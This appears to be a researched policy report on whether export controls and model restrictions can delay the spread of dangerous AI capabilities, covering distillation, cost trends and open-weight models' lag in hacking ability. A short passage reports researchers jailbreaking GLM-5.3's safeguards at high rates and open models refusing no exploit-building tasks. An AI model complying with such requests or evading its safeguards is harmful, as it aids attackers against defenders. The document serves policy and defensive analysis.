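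All of these proposals rely on American law, which does not bind developers in China, where companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. They would also take time to work. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, and rivals might match a model that is dangerous today well before then.

### Gains without a new model

Most of these controls rest on the assumption that a model's abilities are fixed once training ends. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that this assumption is increasingly wrong, and they describe three ways to get more capability from an existing model.

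One way to get more out of a weaker model is to spend more compute when running it. The model can reason for longer, or make many attempts and combine the best parts. With a technique of this kind, a small open-weight model called Qwen3-4B performed about as well as OpenAI's much more capable o3-mini on its high setting. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

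People can also get more capability from an existing model by building a better system around it. This software, which developers call a scaffold, gives the model tools, divides a task into steps and lets several copies work together. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to discover a zero-day vulnerability. In late 2025, a group backed by the Chinese state built a complicated scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code. Goemans and colleagues also include fine-tuning, a short period of further training for a narrow purpose, among these methods. Such methods cost far less than training a frontier model, and one that works can spread as easily as any other information.

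The last way is to combine the model with material its developer does not have, such as classified data on software flaws or unpublished research on pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. Few people have such material, so this matters more for governments than for criminals.

These gains weaken the controls in different ways. A developer may test a model, find it safe and release it, and then somebody may build a scaffold that makes it dangerous. Or an attacker may get enough out of an older open-weight model to not need the restricted one. Chip controls, however, may become more useful in one respect, because running a model for longer takes more compute. Barnett notes that if dangerous results need a great deal of compute, they may be possible only on large clusters that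 governments can monitor. Monitoring large clusters would not help against a good scaffold that runs on a few chips.

### Can the controls buy more than months?

Kapoor argued in June 2026 that restrictions on American models and compute would buy a few months at best, and gave five reasons.

1. Existing defences against distillation have not widened the gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' reasoning, and Anthropic refuses Chinese customers, but open models have kept up.
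2. Chinese developers have made real improvements to their training methods. Cutting them off from American models might push them to innovate more.
3. Once one developer shows that something is possible, others know what to work on. Kapoor compares this to the four-minute mile and cites reasoning models and coding agents as examples.
4. Scaffolds, fine-tuning and extra running time can narrow the gap without a large training run.
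5. Training an advanced model requires no secret. The main techniques are well understood, and job advertisements reveal much of what developers plan to do next. Kapoor considers this the most important reason.

Anthropic's letter to the senators argues the opposite. RANE's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of More Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the letter asked Congress to limit China's access to advanced American compute through export controls, and to clarify antitrust law so that American developers could share information about distillation. Anthropic repeated its call for tighter controls in July, and Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026) describes its claim that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. On this view, the gap is small because the controls leak, and a government could widen it by stopping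 the leaks.

Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so its claims about them deserve some caution. But its evidence weakens Kapoor's first reason. Thousands of fake accounts can get around the ban on Chinese customers, so the ban has hardly been tested. The gap has not widened, which shows that current defences are poor but not whether better ones would work.

Kapoor's fifth reason may even support chip controls. If everyone knows how to train an advanced model, the differences between developers depend more on compute, which the controls restrict. The second and fourth reasons are harder to answer. Export controls don't stop Chinese researchers from finding better training methods, and American regulators can't prevent people from improving models they have already downloaded.

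Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, so rivals had little opportunity to distil it. Their progress since could therefore help show how much they depend on distillation. If they matched the model's ability to find software flaws as quickly as they had matched earlier public models, distillation could not have been the main reason they kept up. A much longer delay would support Anthropic's view that it was. This test is reliable only for the period before a comparable model became public, because rivals could then learn from that one instead.

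Developers could also measure the effect of distillation directly by training two copies of the same model with equal compute, giving only one of them a stronger model's answers, and comparing the results. An American company could do this with its own models, without access to Alibaba's. The experiment would show how much distillation can help, but not how much it helped a particular Chinese developer.

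Tighter chip controls will take longer to show an effect because Chinese companies can keep using the chips they already have. The November rule probably won't affect their models much for a year or more. If enforcement improves and the gap grows to a year or two, Anthropic will have been largely right. If the gap stays at a few months while China's supply of smuggled and rented chips shrinks, Kapoor will have the better case.

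## Why does a given capability become cheaper to obtain?

Even a control that works well today will weaken, because people keep finding cheaper ways to reproduce what an existing model can do. Meanwhile, the most advanced models keep getting more expensive. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Most estimates suggest that the compute needed to match any one of those models has fallen at least threefold a year.

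Both trends can come from the same improvements. A developer that learns to train more efficiently can either match last year's model for less money or spend the same amount and get a better one. Leading developers choose the better model and also increase their budgets. If efficiency triples in a year while compute grows 4.1 times, the new model is trained with the equivalent of about 12 times the old one's compute. Followers can use the same efficiency gains to match the old model for less money. Toner observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

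### Where the savings come from

Cheaper hardware contributes least to the falling cost of a given capability. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. At that rate, costs would take almost nine years to fall to a tenth. The paper estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed to about a third each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Together, the two gains cut the cost by a factor of about 3.9 each year, or 15 over two years.

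Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho points out that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and to text that other models write for training. Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model, is an extreme case. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute. The 3% figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which is reasonable when someone else has already trained it.

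Knowledge also spreads through papers, products and former employees, and the first developer to reach a new level of capability shows others that it can be reached. A developer can withhold its model to prevent rivals from saving money through distillation, but it can't stop chips from getting cheaper or rivals from using published methods.

### Why estimates range from 3 to 60

Barnett reports estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Over two years, that would be a ninefold to 3,600-fold reduction.

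The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used models from 2012 to 2023. It covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The figure of 60 comes from Scher's post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025), which used models from 2023 to 2025. It included gains from post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason through problems.

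Leaving out post-training makes a large difference to estimates of progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open-weight reasoning models whose pretrained versions predicted text equally well. The newer models were still more capable, improving about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. An estimate based on pretraining alone would have missed all of this improvement.

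Ho and colleagues studied how much algorithms had improved at the frontier, while Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly others can match a result with less compute. Catch-up can be faster because followers can distil the leader's model and already know that the goal is achievable. Catch-up is the relevant measure when the target is a fixed capability.

Scher takes a score on an index of ten benchmarks, finds the first model to reach it, and then finds each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly fall in the compute needed. Repeating this for a dozen scores gave falls of 2 to 30,000 times a year, because each line was drawn through between two and eight models. The median was 16. A weighted average of the slopes gave 57, which Scher rounded to 60. The choice of average therefore explains most of the gap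 between 60 and the other recent estimates.

The line with the 30,000-fold fall began with xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less. The difference arose because xAI had been less efficient, not because training became ten times more efficient in that week. When a critic raised this problem, Scher removed Grok 3 and another suspect model. The average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

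Other problems are harder to fix. Companies seldom publish how much compute they used. Newer models may also score well because their developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind, which would make progress look faster than it is. Reasoning models can need less compute to train but more each time they answer. In one of Scher's examples, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat the company's Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because its answers were much longer.

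*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho co-wrote, used both a statistical model and direct observation like Scher's. Its results appear below with the other estimates. The ranges are not strictly comparable, because some are confidence intervals, one is the spread of individual results, and others are based on a researcher's judgement.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
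| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, pretraining only | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistical model | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct observation | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, median of the slopes | 16 times | 2 to 30,000 |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Ho, overall judgement | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The range for the lowest estimate, 3, includes the highest, 60. The researchers also disagree less than those estimates would imply. In late 2025, Scher predicted that within a year somebody would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with a twentieth of its training compute. The critic, who considered the method unreliable, predicted about a thirteenth.

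*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers some support for lower figures, listing three estimates that work out to a factor of roughly three or four a year. They provide less independent confirmation than they seem to, because one concerns training compute, one is a guess by Amodei, and one comes from the falling price of using open models.

A more serious reason for caution is that some improvements work better at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In a very small training run, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. With 30 times more compute, it was 26 times as efficient. Extending the trend to a large modern run gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, although that is far beyond the scale the experiments tested. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent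 Algorithms* explains that this could mislead researchers, because one old invention whose advantage grows with compute can look like a steady supply of new inventions.

If so, some estimates overstate how quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper. Someone copying a 2025 model already uses a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs saves them nothing further. But this can't explain all of the recent falls in cost, because Scher's models all came out years after the transformer. Better data and distillation are more likely explanations.

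A figure of around 10 is therefore a reasonable working estimate, and 3 is probably too low for catch-up. Even 10 may be out of date, because every estimate in the table uses data from before a recent acceleration in pretraining progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's measurements of how well its pretrained models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. These are frontier models, and bigger budgets may explain part of the change, so the cost of copying has not necessarily fallen seven times as fast.

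### How much time does a control buy?

A short calculation turns these rates into time. Let *C*₀ be the cost of a capability when it first appears, and suppose that the cost falls by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years it is *C*₀/*g*^*t*. An actor with a budget *B* can afford the capability when the cost has fallen to *B*, which happens after

*t* = ln(*C*₀/*B*) / ln(*g*)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. A control that multiplies the cost by *k* replaces *C*₀ with *k* × *C*₀, and so adds ln(*k*)/ln(*g*) years to the wait.

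Suppose the capability costs $100 million at first, the actor has $1 million, and a control triples the cost.

| Yearly fall in cost | Wait without the control | Time the control adds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 1 year |
| 10 times | 2 years | about 6 months |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | about 3 months |

The time a control adds does not depend on the actor's budget. If costs fall tenfold a year, a rich company and a poor one both wait an extra six months, though the rich company's wait is shorter to begin with. Long delays are very hard to achieve this way because, at the same rate, a control has to multiply the cost by 10 to add one year, by 100 to add two and by 1,000 to add three.

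Limits on training compute have the same problem. If a model needed 100,000 chips to train, the top of Barnett's range, and the requirement fell tenfold a year, a single chip could in principle do the same work after five years. At 3 times a year it would take about ten and a half years, and at 60 times a year, less than three. A government would have to keep lowering its limit and inspect ever smaller clusters. Barnett thinks that control through compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. His plan therefore also restricts some research, which he thinks is necessary to hold back progress for more than a few months.

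The formula omits the cost of skilled staff, data and failed experiments, all of which would lengthen the wait. It also treats *g* as constant, although progress seems to have sped up, and *k* as constant, although smugglers may get better at evading a control. The published estimates are also for compute rather than money. Combining the 1.3-fold yearly gain from hardware with a threefold gain from algorithms would shorten the first wait in the table from 4.2 years to 3.4.

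The most important omission is that an actor need not train a model. Once any developer publishes a model with the capability, everyone else pays only to run it. How soon others get the capability therefore depends on the budget of the richest developer willing to publish. Suppose training initially costs $100 million and the cost falls tenfold a year. If that developer can spend $30 million, a group with $1 million gets the capability after about six months instead of two years.

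An actor may also steal the weights, distil a hosted model, or buy access through an intermediary. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) assumes that the actor obtains the capability as soon as any one route succeeds. Each route succeeds at some rate per year, and the average wait in years is one divided by the sum of the rates. If training a model has a rate of 0.5 and all the other routes together have another 0.5, the average wait is one year. A control that made training impossible would leave the other 0.5, so the average wait would rise only to two years. The calculation assumes that the routes are independent, which is doubtful, since a government that cracks down on one may well crack down on several.

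### When enforcement becomes too expensive

A government has to deal with every actor who might want the capability, and their budgets and reasons differ. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, offers an economic framework for this larger problem.

An actor decides whether to acquire a capability by comparing its value with its cost. If the cost is $4 million, a group that values the capability at $5 million will buy it, and a group that values it at $1 million will not. A control that triples the cost to $12 million deters the first group. It doesn't affect the second, which would not have bought the capability anyway, or stop a third that values it at $100 million. The control therefore changes the decisions only of actors who value the capability at more than the original cost but less than the raised one. The effect is also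 temporary. If the cost falls tenfold in the next year, it will be $1.2 million even with the control in place, and the first group will buy.

As a capability becomes cheaper, more actors find it worth having, and the number who want it increasingly exceeds the number the authorities will allow to have it. Enforcement has to stop the rest, so the burden grows even if nobody changes the policy or finds a new way to break it. Eventually the burden may exceed what the authorities can sustain.

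To illustrate how quickly this could happen, suppose that 10 unapproved actors want the capability today, that the number grows tenfold a year, and that watching each one costs $1 million. An agency with $500 million could watch 500 actors, a limit it would reach after about 1.7 years. Cutting the cost per actor to $100,000 would give it one more year. A method whose total cost grows more slowly than the number of actors would help more. If quadrupling the number of actors only doubled the total cost, starting from the same $10 million, the agency's money would last 3.4 years.

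Sytsma recommends investing in enforcement methods that can cover more actors without a proportional increase in effort. Checks at a company that many actors must use may work this way. For example, a cloud provider can screen another thousand customers without hiring a thousand more inspectors. These checks become less useful once people can run the model on their own machines.

According to Sytsma, a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. Falling costs alone can therefore weaken a regime but not end it. Sytsma still expects export controls and limits on cloud access to contain capabilities only for a limited time, and wants governments to use that time to build defences.

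Those defences should focus on whatever else an attacker needs to do harm with an AI capability, which may stay scarce after the models have spread. This advice suits biology better than software. Someone who wants to release a pathogen still needs genetic material, equipment and a place to work, and better language models don't make these ten times cheaper each year. A hacker needs little more than a computer, an internet connection and a vulnerable target. Of these, defenders can most easily make vulnerable targets scarce.

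### Could defenders stay ahead?

The falling cost of a capability would matter much less if defenders could always use newer models to hold off attackers. An old capability could then become very cheap without becoming very dangerous, as long as the frontier kept advancing. Toner accepts this argument only in part.

The argument is strongest for software. If a company uses a newer model to find every flaw that an older model could find, and installs all the patches, an attacker with the older model has nothing left to exploit. The argument is weaker for biology, where even a vaccine designed within days would take much longer to test and distribute.

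Even in software, Toner argues, defenders have to work to use their advantage. They have to build the newest capabilities into widely used security products before attackers get them, and help the operators of critical infrastructure change their practices. That takes time, so it needs to happen during the adaptation buffer. Many useful measures, such as stockpiling protective equipment, do not require a better model. Toner also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders who had prepared for the older models would then face capabilities closer to those of current ones.

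Restriction may keep the best models from defenders as well as attackers. In Commey's model, sophisticated attackers under restriction take about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute, and ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. After one year, an attacker has a 61% chance of having found one, compared with 50% for a defender. These rates are assumed rather than measured, but the direction is plausible because a state intelligence agency can steal weights or set up thousands of fake accounts, while a hospital's IT department can't.

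Commey does not conclude that developers should therefore release everything. Opportunistic attackers, who lack the means to find a substitute, would gain almost the full benefit of a public release, so the case for restriction is strongest where the likely attackers are amateurs. Against a well-funded state, the case depends much more on how many defenders the developer gives access to and how quickly they can start using the model.

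## How far do freely available models lag behind the leading ones?

Restricting a model achieves much less once anyone can download an equivalent. In most measurements from 2026, freely available models lagged the leading ones by two to seven months, depending on which ability the researchers tested and which dates they counted from.

### How researchers compute a lag

Researchers give open and closed models the same tests and look for the first closed model that did at least as well as the open one. If an open model with score *s* comes out on day *T*, then

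lag = *T* − (the first day on which a closed model scored *s* or more)

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) applied this rule to an index of general ability that allows comparisons over several years. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model on public sale to reach that level, on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

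That figure was correct only on the day of release. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, and by 3 December it had reached 93 days. Other open models were further behind at release: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, came out on 1 December with a lag of 175 days. The short lag therefore depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models.

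Small errors in a model's score can greatly change its estimated lag. On Epoch AI's general index, Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. The lag was 256 days if GPT-5 is the right match, but 153 days if Gemini 3 Pro is. Epoch AI's margins of error for these scores are several points wide, so it isn't possible to tell from the index which match is right.

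### Measurements of hacking ability

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, compares two Chinese open-weight models with closed ones. The two models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, attempted 70 tasks, such as exploiting a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest required more than ten years in the field. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

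AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months combines these two results. AISI treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. A model may also stall on a range because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

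The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model about four months behind on hacking, but six months behind in general ability. Kimi K3 lagged more in hacking than in general ability. In a joint test by the two institutes, it failed on all 41 tasks to make the target run an attacker's code, the most serious outcome an exploit can have. The leading models succeeded on 20 tasks on average, according to NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests this may be because Kimi K3 learned mostly from Claude's answers on general knowledge and programming. A short lag in general ability therefore doesn't guarantee a short lag in a dangerous ability such as hacking.

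By October, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 led the open models at hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's cybersecurity index to estimate its lag. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162), which OpenAI released in March and April. Claude Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

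### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

In December, AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new cyber ranges. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models had the same tools and that AISI turned off Mythos 5's safeguards. The first range simulates a small company that follows basic security advice and has antivirus software on every machine. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the results.

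| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, a small company network | Completed 3 of 10 attempts | Completed 2 of 10 attempts |
| A harder version of Doing Life | Completed once | Came close but never finished |
| Zero Energy, the hardest range | Never completed | Never completed |

Ten attempts per model are too few to show that Kimi is better. Two models that each succeed a quarter of the time would get different totals in about four out of five such comparisons. The test could also miss a real difference, since a model that succeeds half the time would get three or fewer successes in about one out of six sets of ten attempts. "Comparable" is therefore the right word, as long as it allows for a fairly large gap in either direction.

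Mythos 5 was no longer at the frontier by then. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed Zero Energy in AISI tests reported a week earlier. The lag is about five months, counting from June to the publication of Kimi's weights in November, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

Moonshot says it removed hacking data before publishing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). If so, Kimi still reached at least the level of Mythos 5 despite the removal, and Moonshot could probably have published a more dangerous model. It is hard to tell from this result how much distillation helped, because Moonshot could have learned from GPT-5.5, which was another big advance in hacking ability and had been public since April.

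### Why the figures differ

The size of the gap depends mostly on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the leading American models at the time. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn a vulnerability into a working attack.

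Public tests can also overstate the ability of a model whose developer trained it on similar problems. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 on a well-known public set of programming problems and found them about six percentage points apart. On CAISI's own unpublished test, in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. An estimate of the lag based on the public test alone would probably have been too short.

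Easy tests have a similar effect. When the best models all score close to the maximum, a weaker model can look nearly as good as a much stronger one. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview looked similar for this reason, until harder tests showed that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

Researchers also measure the lag to different dates. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months runs to October, although GLM-5.3 came out in August. Measured to its release, the same scores would give a lag of roughly four to six months, close to AISI's estimate. The choice of date also affects the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, though by less. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), customers could use the model online from 23 October, 12 days before the weights were due. Counting to that date would cut Raschka's figure from 64 days to 52. Z.ai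 likewise held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after announcing the model. The relevant date for containment is when the weights become public, because the developer can still cut off customers until then.

The starting date is harder to establish. A closed model may exist for months before its developer sells it, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Open developers also need time between training and release. Lags based on release dates are therefore a poor measure of how far apart the companies are in their research. They are more useful for estimating how long the public will go without a given capability, but restricted models complicate that estimate too. Raschka counts only models on public sale, whereas AISI counts Mythos 5. Defenders with early access to a restricted model have more time to prepare than the lag measured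 from the first public release.

### What attackers can actually use

Most of these tests measure what a model can do without its safeguards. CAISI, for example, turned off the filters around the closed models to see their full ability. Criminals usually face those filters, so the measured lag can overstate how much less useful open models are to them than closed ones. If a closed model blocks most of their requests, an open model several months behind may be the most capable one they can use.

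Open models refuse some requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking questions, but it never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, so an outside test of the comparison would be useful. Whatever that test found, users could still remove an open model's safeguards.

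Hardware is more of an obstacle. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, just holding them would take 2.8 terabytes of memory, or 35 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Few amateurs own that much hardware, but they can rent chips or pay a company that hosts the model. AISI spent only about $42 on each successful attack by Kimi. Renting does give the hosting company a chance to notice misuse.

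Models small enough to run at home take longer to catch up than larger ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year. A criminal who wants complete privacy and cheap equipment may have to wait longer than one who is willing to rent more powerful hardware.

### Is the lag shrinking?

The measurements don't show a steady trend. The table gives them in order, with lags converted to months.

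| Date of measurement | Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 2025 | AISI | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General | About 6 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
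| November 2026 | Raschka | General | About 2 months |
| December 2026 | AISI | Hacking | About 5 months |

AISI has the best evidence that the lag has shrunk, because it measured the lag both times. But its July figure is based on two open models, and it did not publish the 2025 tests in detail. The general lag measured by Epoch AI grew slightly over a similar period. It is reasonable to think that open models caught up somewhat in hacking between 2025 and mid-2026, but there is little sign that they have caught up much further since.

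There is less evidence on biology than on hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading models on both hacking and biology tasks. AISI warns against applying its figures to anything other than hacking.

### Rising danger with a steady lag

The danger from freely available models can rise even if the lag never changes. If the best open model always trails the best closed one by the same number of months, each advance reaches the public after that delay, and open models improve as fast as closed ones did earlier. Open models could become more dangerous even if the lag lengthened, as long as they kept improving.

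The events of 2026 fit this pattern. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI cautioned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat those jumps. With a lag of four to seven months, similar open models would have appeared between August and November. GLM-5.3 came close to the April models in August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the newer Mythos 5 in November.

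Other tests also show open models passing capability levels that matter in themselves. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the security company Irregular had seen from an open model. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. For a fixed-capability target, these results matter more than the gap with the newest closed model.

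Results from AISI's ranges still don't show how often real attacks would succeed, because the ranges have no human defenders, who might spot a failed attempt and shut the intruder out. In the simulation, a model that completes three attempts in ten would have about an 83% chance of at least one success in five tries. On a well-defended network, it might not get another try after its first failure.

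Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the leading closed models of December 2026 sometime in 2027. If AISI's estimate of the lag holds, that will happen between April and July. Defenders who can already use the newest closed models have until then to find and fix the flaws those models can exploit.

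## What did defenders gain while Claude Mythos was restricted?

Defenders found far more software flaws than they fixed. Companies that searched their own code with Claude Mythos Preview seem to have gained the most. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, received thousands of reports and had patched about one flaw in eight by November 2026. It is hard to tell how much defenders gained from the restriction itself, because Anthropic also paid for a lot of searching and OpenAI released a model with broadly similar capabilities within weeks.

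### What the model could do

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. For many flaws that still had no patch, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details. Once a patch exists, Anthropic can publish the details, and anyone can check that they produce the same hash.

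AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* supports the claim that the model was a real advance. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, but got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network rather than on its industrial control equipment. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, but could not say how it would do against strong defences.

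In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had been using this version since April, so the first test had understated what they could do with Mythos.

Epoch AI asked in June whether Anthropic had exaggerated, and gave separate answers for exploiting flaws and finding them. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploitation, into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

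The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. At 21 organisations, serious vulnerabilities recorded in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline. But defenders were spending much more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same effort. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

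Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in this work is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. That could still help defenders a lot, because people have to check what the model finds.

### Who had access

Anthropic's programme for defenders, Project Glasswing, had 12 founding partners, including Anthropic itself. The others were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

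Starting with software makers made sense because a single patch from Microsoft or the Linux developers can protect millions of machines. But this left out many organisations with a lot to protect, including the US Federal Reserve. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the model (Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026)). The Fed itself then went without access for at least three months (CNBC's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026)). Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate on 15 July that he was still asking for access and that the Fed did not decide who received it.

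The Fed could not use the model that had prompted its warning to the banks, and neither the Fed nor Anthropic told CNBC why. The Fed could still install software makers' patches and search its own systems with public models.

PYMNTS reported that OpenAI suggested to investors that Anthropic may have limited access to Mythos because it lacked computing power, which Anthropic disputed. The two companies compete, so the suggestion deserves some caution. If it was right, a developer with more computing power might not restrict access.

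OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-5.5 to the public in April with safeguards and kept a separate version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for vetted security work. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5-Cyber also took over the whole network in its best attempts at The Last Ones. Boaz Barak of OpenAI urged Anthropic to release Mythos too, even if the public version refused too many security requests at first, arguing that a developer learns much more about a model once people are using it.

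Anthropic moved towards that approach over the following months.

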